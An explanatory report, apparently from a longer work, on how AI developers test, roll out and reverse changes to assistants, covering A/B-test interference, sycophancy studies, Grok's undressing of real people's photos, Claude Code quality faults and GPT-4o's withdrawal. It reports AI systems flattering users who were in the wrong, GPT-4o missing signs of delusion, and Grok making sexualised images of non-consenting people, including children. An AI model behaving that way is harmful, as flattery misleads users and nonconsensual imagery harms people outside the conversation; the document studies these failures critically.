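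### Advice that discourages an apology

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about quarrels like this one. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT, so the figure may not describe current assistants.

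The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of such advice. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Those who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, willingness to repair was lower after the agreeable reply, by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50% after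 the agreeable one.

People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to come back, but these replies also made them less willing to make peace. A company that compared the two versions by ratings and retention would have released the agreeable one.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues labelled replies as coming from an AI system or from another person, although software had written all of them. Participants trusted the replies labelled as AI less, but those replies changed their judgments just as much. The maker's notice at the start of a conversation may therefore do little to protect the sister, even if the man reads it carefully.

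The experiments studied only one person in each conflict, and mostly measured what that person intended to do. Nobody asked the other person whether they received an apology or wanted one. Repairing the relationship isn't always the right outcome, since someone who has left a violent partner shouldn't feel obliged to apologise. Each participant also read only one reply or had only one short conversation. Cheng told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, an effect that would take much longer to appear.

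The researchers did not include a neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as implicit approval. The milder default begins by acknowledging that a refusal hurts, and the man may take this as agreement even if the assistant endorses nothing. The maker's guardrail would miss this because it only counts endorsements. Without contacting the sister, reviewers could also count how often the assistant considers the other person's point of view, which was less common in the agreeable replies in the experiments.

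### Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real people, and a few words were enough to make it show someone undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that some of these people were children. It cites a total of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, from research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

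AI Forensics, a research group, analysed images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A Google model classified 2% as 18 or younger. Software can get ages wrong, and posts that mention Grok are not a representative sample of everything it made.

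This permissive default harmed people who had asked for nothing. The user got the picture he wanted and had no reason to complain, and the woman in it may not have known it existed.

If X had first released the feature to a random half of its users and counted how many people in each arm became the subject of a sexualised image, the difference between the two counts would have been about zero. Having the feature doesn't make someone more likely to be a target. Users in the treatment arm would have made pictures of people in both arms, as well as people with no account, and both counts would have risen equally.

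X announced a fix within weeks. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, so the protection depended on local law. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

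Complaints are a poor way to find such pictures. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, criticise EU rules for relying on victims to discover and report the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images of themselves online at the time, and some of the other search results may never have led to an actual image. The audit wasn't about Grok, but a developer could use the same method to look for victims who don't know they have anything to report.

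### Gains and losses that cancel out

A developer has records of every user in a test, so it can see differences that no single user can, but it will miss them if it looks only at averages. Suppose ten people each use an assistant once a week, and a new version doubles the average to two. Everyone may now use it twice a week, or five people may use it four times while the other five have stopped.

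LinkedIn built a measure to distinguish such cases, which Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fairness through Experimentation*. They borrowed the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare the distribution of income between countries. For *n* people with outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the index is

*A* = 1 − [average of *x*^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ average of *x*

Here ε measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. With ε at 0.5, the calculation takes the square root of each person's outcome, averages the roots and squares the result. If everyone comes twice, that gives 2, the same as the ordinary average, and the index is 0. If five people come four times and five never come, it gives 1, half the ordinary average, and the index is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A manager with this ε would accept half as many total visits if everyone came equally often.

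LinkedIn computed the index for each arm of every experiment and tested whether the arms differed by more than chance would produce. Each month, a team picked the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction, and met the people who had run them. Those people often hadn't intended the effect. Changes that did not change the average often helped some members and hurt others, and LinkedIn cancelled one promotion of a feature for this reason. Faster pages mostly helped the least active members, who may have slower phones and connections.

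Saint-Jacques and colleagues also noticed that a test can reduce inequality among its participants while increasing it across the site. If a feature goes only to moderate and heavy users and helps the moderate ones, those two groups become more alike. But the moderate users also move further ahead of light users, who were not in the test. The researchers therefore also estimate the effect on all the site's members.

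The index compares distributions and doesn't follow individuals, so it would stay the same if a change made half the users better off and the other half worse off by swapping their places. Its usefulness also depends on what the developer measures. Equal numbers of visits to a flattering assistant would not show that it serves users well, so the developer should apply the index to something like the share of each person's questions that get a correct answer. The index also covers only people with accounts.

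### How a random test can get the sign wrong

Analysts usually assume that a person's outcome depends only on the version that person received. When it also depends on the versions other people received, statisticians call this interference. A simple model shows how badly it can mislead a developer:

outcome = *a* + *b* × (own treatment) + *c* × (share of contacts treated)

Own treatment is 1 if a person has the new version and 0 otherwise. The constant *a* is the outcome when nobody has it, *b* is what a person gains from having it herself, and *c* is what she gains or loses if all her contacts have it.

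Suppose a default coaches people to argue their side of a family quarrel. The outcome is their satisfaction with how the quarrel ended, on a 100-point scale, and the contacts are the relatives they quarrel with. Coaching gets a person more of what they want, so *b* is +2. But when their relatives are coached too, nobody gives way and the quarrel drags on, so *c* is −3.

The maker gives the default to a random fraction *q* of users. Because the software ignores family ties when it assigns people, both arms have the same expected share of treated contacts, which is *q*. The average outcomes are

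treatment arm: *a* + *b* + *c* × *q*

control arm: *a* + *c* × *q*

When analysts subtract one from the other, the last term cancels, leaving *b*, or +2. After a full release, all users and their contacts have the new default, so the change from the original situation is *b* + *c*, or −1.

| Share of users with the new default | Change in the treatment arm | Change in the control arm | Result of the test | Average change for all users |
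|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.97 | −0.03 | +2 | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −1.50 | +2 | −0.50 |
| 99%, with a 1% holdout | −0.97 | −2.97 | +2 | −0.99 |
| 100% | −1.00 | No control arm | No test | −1.00 |

The test shows the same positive result at every stage, even though users as a whole are worse off from the start. A larger sample would only make the maker more certain of +2. A holdout doesn't help either, because people in it quarrel with relatives who have the new default and do even worse than everyone else. The maker might notice satisfaction falling in both arms, but it could easily attribute the fall to the season or a news event.

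Asking each user for consent doesn't solve the problem. A man is two points better off with the coach than without it, no matter how many of his relatives have it, so he could understand the whole model and still sensibly accept. But if everyone accepts, everyone loses a point, and anyone who then opts out alone loses another two. Economists call this a social dilemma, and people can get out of it only by deciding together.

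*c* can also be positive. If an assistant helps people write clearer messages, everyone who receives them benefits too, and an ordinary test understates the value of the release. The model is also simplified. It assumes that harm grows in proportion to the share of contacts treated, but there might be no harm until most of a family has the coach.

### LinkedIn's experiments on weak ties

LinkedIn's tests of "People You May Know", which suggests new contacts, show what careful researchers can do about interference and what remains hard. Researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford analysed experiments from 2015 and 2019 that covered more than 20 million members. Some versions of the algorithm suggested more close contacts and others more distant ones, with closeness judged partly by how many connections two people shared. During the experiments, members made about two billion new connections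 and found 600,000 new jobs.

The researchers wanted to know which connections lead to jobs. They counted a connection as leading to a job when one member joined a company where the other had been working for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year before that. In ordinary records, stronger ties seemed to matter more. When the researchers used the random variation instead, the pattern reversed, and moderately weak ties helped most. The chance that a new contact would lead to a job rose with the number of shared connections up to about ten, then fell.

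No member could have discovered this. Someone whose suggestions favoured close contacts saw a plausible list of people she half knew. Nothing on the screen showed that other members were getting different suggestions, or that hers were less likely to help her find work a year later. She would have had no reason to rate the list badly.

The researchers checked for three kinds of interference between members. Treated members might have posted or messaged more and so affected their contacts, but their behaviour barely changed. A member might have received an invitation before she could send her own, but members in different arms received similar numbers of invitations. New connections might have altered other members' suggestions, but LinkedIn was large enough to replace any name that dropped off a list.

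Those checks make the comparison of ties much more credible, but none of them accounts for competition for jobs. When a member gets a job through a new contact, another applicant doesn't get it. So the experiments give good evidence about which ties help the person who has them, which corresponds to *b*, but they don't establish how many more people would find work if LinkedIn gave everyone more weak ties.

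### When people's work becomes more alike

Competition between users also matters when an assistant helps them write. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. A random third worked alone, a third could get one idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had help rated the five-idea group's stories about 8% more novel than those written alone. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more, so readers as a group got a narrower range.

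Changing the model can produce this effect by itself. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base version of GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less varied, but those written with the base model were not. The text people contributed themselves stayed as diverse as before, so the similarity came mainly from the model's suggestions.

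Both studies were small and used models that are now several generations old, so a developer can't use them to predict how much its next update will narrow what people write. They do show that it should measure this. An ordinary analysis gives each user a score and averages the scores, but similarity can only be measured between texts. The analyst has to take many pairs of replies within each arm, calculate how alike the replies in each pair are, and compare the two arms' averages. This needs no new experiment, and a developer can do it before release by running the same constructed requests through both versions. Greater similarity is more of a concern in stories, job applications and political arguments than in answers to factual questions, where correct answers should agree.

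The analysis shows whether the replies have become more alike, but not the effects of almost everyone using them. An employer may not mind three similar cover letters in a pile of 300, but if 200 are similar, the letters no longer help her choose, and applicants lose the advantage that a test on 1% of users suggested they would have.

### Designs that can recover the missing effect

The maker can find *c* only if some people have many more treated contacts than others. Four designs can create that difference or reach the affected people directly, and each has a drawback.

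**Randomising whole groups.** The maker could give the new default to every user in some towns and to none in others. If people quarrel only with relatives in the same town, the difference between the towns is *b* + *c*, the quantity that matters for a full release. The cost is a loss of precision, because people in one town have a lot in common and each additional person tells the maker less. The required sample grows by a factor of

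1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of users in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 users in each town and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. An arm of 50,000 people in 50 towns is then worth about 4,500 people assigned one by one.

Relatives also live in different towns. If a fraction *s* of a person's contacts are in the same group, the test estimates *b* + *s* × *c*. When *s* is one half, the result in the example is +0.5, which still has the wrong sign. The maker would see a loss only if more than two-thirds of a person's contacts were in the group. A social network can build groups from its members' connections, but a chat company usually doesn't know who a user's relatives are, and it would have to search private conversations to find out. It could more reasonably use groups it already knows, such as family plans or the staff of a business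 customer.

The maker could vary the share of users who get the new default, giving it to 10% in some towns and 90% in others. In the example, people without the coach lose 0.3 points in the first set of towns and 2.7 in the second. Dividing the extra loss of 2.4 points by the difference in share, 0.8, gives the true *c* of −3. A comparison within each town gives *b*.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly varied the share of job seekers who were offered help across 235 local areas, from none to all. Job seekers who were offered help were more likely to find stable work than those who were not, but part of the gain came at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help. An ordinary trial would have counted that loss as part of the programme's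 success. The design requires very high exposure in some places while the effect is still unknown, so a company shouldn't use it when the suspected harm is serious.

**Alternating versions over time.** A company could instead switch a whole city between versions in random order, which suits an agent that books restaurant tables. In a test on individuals, a faster agent looks like an improvement partly because it takes tables that the control group would have had. If everyone in the city has the same agent on any given evening, neither group can take tables from the other, and this false gain disappears. However, a four-week test provides only 28 evenings to compare, no matter how many people dine out. The effect of each version must also end when the version changes. The method would therefore not work for family quarrels, because a message the man sends on Monday still affects his sister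 on Tuesday.

**Surveying people who don't use the product.** The most direct way to learn how the sister fares is to ask her, but the maker can't write to her without revealing that her brother had discussed her with an assistant. It can instead recruit pairs of relatives who both agree to take part, give one of each pair the assistant and question both. If 60% of the people without the assistant say that a recent disagreement ended fairly, the maker needs about 400 pairs in each arm to detect a fall to 50%, by the usual sample-size rule. Pairs who volunteer together are probably on better terms than most, so the study may understate the harm.

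A general survey of residents in treated and untreated towns avoids that bias and doesn't expose anyone's conversations, but it dilutes the effect. If one resident in twenty has been in a quarrel that involved the assistant, a ten-point effect on those people becomes half a point in the survey, and detecting it takes 400 times as many respondents as a survey of only those people would.

The study of pairs is the best first test of a change in how the assistant handles quarrels, because it needs the fewest people, measures the outcome that worries the maker most, and includes only people who have agreed to take part.

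### Who can speak for people outside the test

Someone still has to decide whether a benefit to users justifies harm to others, and the people harmed usually take no part in the decision.

The developer knows most about the change and can stop it within minutes. But it also profits from pleased users and loses nothing directly when a non-user suffers, so it shouldn't be the only judge of the decision. Before each test, it should at least list who else the change could affect, which would help any outsider who reviews the decision.

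A review board can be more independent, especially if outsiders hold a majority. But a company that copies university review boards will also adopt their focus on participants. Under the Common Rule, those boards must weigh risks to research subjects but should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board for live AI tests would need explicit instructions to consider people outside both arms of the test, and the authority to delay a release on their behalf.

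A panel of affected people can identify harms that experts overlook. Someone whose former partner has circulated altered pictures of her could have told X how people would use an image editor that undresses strangers. For the quarrel default, the maker might invite people whose relatives rely heavily on chatbots. Such a panel can't represent everyone and is easy to ignore, and the company will be tempted to choose agreeable members. The company should have an outside organisation select the panel, and should answer the panel's objections in writing before a release.

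Regulators have powers that the others lack. The British regulator Ofcom can demand information and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On January 12, 2026, it opened an investigation into X over the Grok images. One of the duties it listed was to update the assessment of illegal-content risks before making any significant change to the service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

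But the law limits whom a regulator can protect, and investigations can take many months. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began, and had made no finding on the illegal images. In December, an EU ban took effect on tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued that removing such images afterwards is not nearly enough. The ban limits future releases, but it came almost a year too late to protect the people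 in the Grok images.

These bodies work best together. Before the test, a panel can say which effects to look for, and a board can hold the release until the developer has looked for them. The regulator can check the records later and punish a company that ignored the panel or the board.

Developers may object that they can't trace every indirect effect, and they are right about diffuse ones. Nobody expects the maker of a better spreadsheet to find the person whose job it eliminates. A company can't predict how giving its AI a slightly more formal tone will change the letters people write across a country, and trying to find out could mean monitoring people who never agreed to deal with the company. If it had to prove that a change harmed nobody, it could never release anything, including improvements that help non-users.

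The objection is much weaker when the affected person is already part of the request. Grok had the woman's photograph, and the assistant has a description of the sister and of what her brother wants from her. Neither company needs to trace anyone to know that these people exist. The duty to look for effects should therefore be strongest when a request concerns an identifiable person who could be seriously harmed. When the effects are small for each person and spread across a population, a developer can reasonably do less. It can measure similarity and inequality with data it already holds, and use a group test when it has a specific reason to expect that one person's gain makes others worse off.

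By that standard, the maker isn't ready to roll out its milder default to more users. It should first recruit the pairs of relatives and ask panel members to read replies from both versions as if they were the person being discussed. If the relatives who don't have the assistant report that disagreements end less fairly under the new default, the maker should withdraw it, however highly users rate it.

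## Watching the rollout and reversing it

If the study of relatives finds no harm, the maker can give its milder default to the first 1% of users. Someone then has to watch the release and be able to end it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic took 34 days to reverse one change to Claude Code and 15 days to fix another, although users had complained for weeks.

### What must be ready before the first stage

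The maker should name one person who can stop the release alone, at any hour, and a deputy to cover for her. She shouldn't need a manager's approval, and her pay shouldn't depend on how many people use the assistant. The maker can require a second signature to widen the release, because exposing more users needlessly can harm them, which is worse than setting the maker back a few days.

She needs written thresholds, agreed before anyone has seen a result. She also needs an earlier version that still runs. Engineers should have tested the rollback by moving staff to the new default and back in the middle of a conversation, because the old default will read the replies the new one wrote and may continue in the same manner. Rollback is slower for software on users' own machines. When Anthropic reversed a Claude Code fault in January 2026, two days after introducing it, an engineer told Hacker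 News readers to run an update command to make sure they had the latest version.

Complaints should reach her within a day, along with the version, the setting of every feature flag and, if the user agrees, the conversation. To interpret them, she needs a dated list of all recent changes to the product, including other teams' changes.

### Three faults in Claude Code

When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. For some users, the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, so the company made medium the default on March 4. It later called this the wrong trade-off in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

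Anthropic explained the change in an in-product dialog. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) said that users could opt out there, and that the tool displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. After people complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector. Most users still kept medium effort. One person in the Hacker News thread was unaware of the change until the results became much worse, and lost perhaps a day repairing the work.

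A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that people are content with a default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 because of user feedback, even though few users had switched away from the default.

The caching bug began on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session idle for more than an hour, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers had to reprocess text they would otherwise have stored. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

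On April 16, alongside the new Opus 4.7 model, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem. Broader evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

### Why the faults looked like random variation

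Imagine two programmers who use Claude Code. Ann has set the effort to high and returns to the same session after lunch every day. Ben uses the default effort and starts a new session for each task. On March 4 only Ben's results get worse, and on March 26 only Ann's do. On April 8, Ben reports that the tool has recovered and Ann replies that it is still broken. Both are right, but an engineer who reads their messages together will find no single symptom and no single date on which Claude Code got worse.

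Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. The effects of its fixes were also hard to see in the overall feedback, because the caching bug continued for three days after the company restored high effort, and the company added the brevity instruction six days after fixing the bug.

Benchmark results vary too, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. MarginLab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach about 13.8 points to rule out chance with 50 results, 4.8 points with 350, and 2.3 points with 1,400. Detecting a three-point drop would therefore take more than two weeks of daily runs, but the brevity instruction lasted only four days. A SWE-bench co-author,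 commenting on Hacker News about a similar daily test, recommended running 300 tasks from that programming benchmark five or ten times a day, which would cost 30 to 60 times as much as running 50 tasks once a day.

### What staff and evaluations missed

Anthropic's evaluations detected the drawback of medium effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind it. A more sensitive test wouldn't have corrected that misjudgment.

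The change that introduced the caching bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic described as a corner case. But Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

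Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One was a test of message queuing that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers who tested the public version therefore did not see the bug. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

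Users of a product with many experiments may each get a different version. Ten independent on-off flags allow 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, and a fault may appear in only some of them. To reproduce a problem that a user reported, an engineer needs to know that user's flag settings.

The evaluations for the brevity instruction covered too little. Anthropic found the loss through ablation, removing one line of the system prompt at a time and measuring the effect. It also said that the instruction caused the loss in combination with other prompt changes. Removing a line from the finished prompt can reveal a combined effect that testing the line alone in an older prompt may miss.

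Afterwards, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public build, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. For any change that might make the model less capable, it promised a waiting period for problems to emerge, broader evaluations and a gradual rollout. The promise of a gradual rollout suggests that it had not consistently released such changes in stages before.

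InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after April 20. These may have been separate from the line Anthropic removed. Either way, a company should check a rollback by examining what users receive.

### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar problem the previous summer, though in the systems that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that on August 5 its servers began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to machines configured for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong machines, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind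 of server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

A configuration error made on August 25 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. At about the same time, new code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The bug could make a model drop the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

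Anthropic had released changes to small canary groups first, but a canary group is a poor detector of a fault that affects few requests. Suppose that 10% of ordinary requests fail and 20% of misrouted ones do. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points. By the sample-size rule, detecting that rise takes

16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0008² = 2.25 million requests in each arm

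An analyst who knew which server handled each request could compare about 144 misrouted requests with 144 others. Recording each request's path can therefore help far more than enlarging the canary group.

Anthropic gave other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations missed the damage. Privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. And when complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

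The company promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. These would probably have missed the faults of 2026, which were in Claude Code and did not affect the underlying API. To catch such faults, an evaluation has to go through the same software as the user's request.

### Which signals worked, and how quickly

| Fault | How long it lasted | What led to the fix |
|---|---|---|
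| Misrouted requests, 2025 | 30 days until the first fix | An investigation prompted by growing user reports |
| Corrupted characters, 2025 | 8 days | The same investigation |
| Compiler bug, 2025 | About 9 days on Haiku 3.5 and 17 on Opus 3 | Anthropic's own observation on Haiku 3.5, then user reports about Opus 3 |
| Medium effort, 2026 | 34 days | User feedback |
| Caching bug, 2026 | 15 days | User reports, then more than a week of work to confirm the cause |
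| Brevity instruction, 2026 | 4 days | Ablation with broader evaluations |

Complaints were most useful when they contained examples. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a detailed complaint on April 2, 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She had analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude increasingly edited code before researching the problem. Her team also used a script to catch Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the script recorded no violations before early March and about ten a day afterwards.

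Anthropic restored high effort five days after her complaint and fixed the caching bug three days later. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback through the tool or posted reproducible examples helped it find the faults, though the timing doesn't prove that she prompted either repair. She dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes, so Anthropic's explanation doesn't fully fit her evidence. Cherny attributed part of the decline to another default, introduced on February 9, that lets the model decide how long to think. He also warned that the tool had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, which could have distorted her analysis.

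Outside measurements of quality were harder to interpret. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. It also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models. Veracode's figures compare different models and are nearly equal, so they can't establish that Claude Code declined in March.

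How a company answers complaints affects whether it keeps receiving them. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Users also don't complain about faults they haven't seen, and an automated pipeline can pass bad code through several steps before a person looks at it.

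Ablation gave the fastest result in the table, although engineers were already searching for faults when the brevity instruction went out. The method works only if the evaluation is sensitive enough to detect the loss. We know less about how quickly evaluations of the public build find faults, because Anthropic adopted them more widely only afterwards. A test that left a session idle for an hour and then checked whether the reasoning was still there could have found the caching bug the same day, if it had tried both versions of the reasoning display.

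If users are being harmed, the developer should first reverse every recent change that could be responsible. It can then restore the changes one at a time on test machines to find the cause, while users stay on the earlier version.

### What a reversal costs

A rollback also brings back whatever was wrong with the earlier version. When Claude Code returned to high effort, some users had longer waits again. The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 still flattered users.

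The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows how much harder it is to reverse a rollout once people depend on the version released. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. OpenAI gave no notice period, as Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, and old conversations reopened in the new model. Altman announced the next day that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He later wrote, in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work "was a mistake".

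Some of the early anger had a technical cause. Altman said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that GPT-5's router had failed for part of the first day and made the model seem "way dumber". OpenAI could repair the router, but it couldn't satisfy people who missed GPT-4o without bringing the old model back.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from those first days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% described attachment to it as a companion or friend. Posts that described the change as forced were more than three times as likely as most others to demand rights or a choice, though only 31 posts used such strong language. The posts came from 381 accounts that chose to use a protest hashtag, so they can't show how common these feelings were.

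Users' attachment to a model makes their complaints harder to use as a signal to stop a rollout. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Shortly before withdrawing GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company then restored the model, with that weakness, to people who had asked for it. Engineers can find a fault more easily when a complaint includes a wrong answer. If users complain that the assistant has become cold, they may be describing a real loss, but that doesn't show the warmer version was better for them.

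OpenAI partly addressed the weakness in September 2025 by switching sensitive conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This kept the old version available with extra protection, but some users objected that they were no longer getting the model they had selected.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if GPT-4o ever left again. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI (2026)). The share was higher among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. In April ChatGPT had more than 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users, according to Nolan. If subscribers were as likely as others to be active on a given day, 0.1% of all users would be nearly 2% of subscribers.

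Six more months of access didn't end the protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. As with Lai's sample, people selected themselves by using the hashtag, and here a language model coded the posts. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people were building their own versions of GPT-4o before it was retired.

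Reversing a change doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits on April 23, which compensated them for some of the usage the caching bug had consumed, but the reset couldn't remove the faulty code that people had already put into their products.

### A stopping rule for the family quarrel

The maker has promised that its milder default will endorse accusations no more often than the old one, which does so in 4% of quarrels. No test can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the maker has to decide how large a rise the evidence must rule out before each step. It chooses 1 percentage point before moving from 1% of users to 5%, half a point before moving to 25%, and a quarter of a point before each later step.

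| What the named person sees | What she does |
|---|---|
| One confirmed reply that encourages a threat or violence | Sets the flag to zero at once |
| A 95% interval for the change in premature endorsements that lies wholly above zero | Sets the flag to zero |
| A complaint whose example engineers can reproduce on the new default but not the old one | Sets the flag to zero until they have fixed the fault |
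| Three similar complaints in a week that engineers can't reproduce | Stops widening and has reviewers compare conversations from both arms |
| Unequal arms or missing records | Stops widening and disregards the comparison |
| An interval that includes zero but extends past the limit for the stage | Holds for one more week, then returns everyone to the old default if the result is still unclear |
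| An interval below the limit, and none of the problems above | Widens to the next stage after at least a week |

She reads the intervals at planned times and uses a sequential test for daily alarms. Suppose the first week shows premature endorsements in 4.0% of quarrels under the old default and 4.3% under the new one. With 10,000 people in each arm, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.25 to +0.85 points. It includes zero and stays below 1 point, so she can widen the release. If the next stage shows the same difference with 50,000 people in each arm, the interval runs from about +0.05 to +0.55 points. The increase is now very unlikely to be due to chance, so she sets the flag to zero.

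Neither high ratings nor messages from people who like the new default can override any row of the table. During the ramp, she can withdraw the new default quickly because few people have got used to it. After a full release, she should still act at once if the default encourages violence. For a lesser fault, such as a small rise in premature endorsements, the maker can correct the default in place if a tested repair is ready within days. Otherwise the maker should return to the old default, which it must keep running until the three-month holdout ends.

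## Telling users, and letting outsiders check

By the time the named person withdraws the milder default at the 5% stage, about 500,000 people have used the assistant with it on. The maker then has to decide how much to tell those people, the other 9.5 million users, and any outsider who wants to check its account of what happened.

### When to tell, whom to tell and what users can do

OpenAI has used ChatGPT's release notes to give notice of changes as they began, during rollout and after they were made. On February 9, 2026, it announced a test of advertisements as the test began. It said the test would start with a subset of logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans, and explained how they could hide ads and manage personalisation. On October 26, while a rollout was under way, it said that some Plus and Pro users might see a different model and effort level in certain default presets,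 but did not say which users or why. It disclosed the January 10 cut in thinking time in an entry dated February 4, 25 days later. In the same entry, it disclosed another small cut made on February 3 and said that it adjusts the default based on "ongoing experiments".

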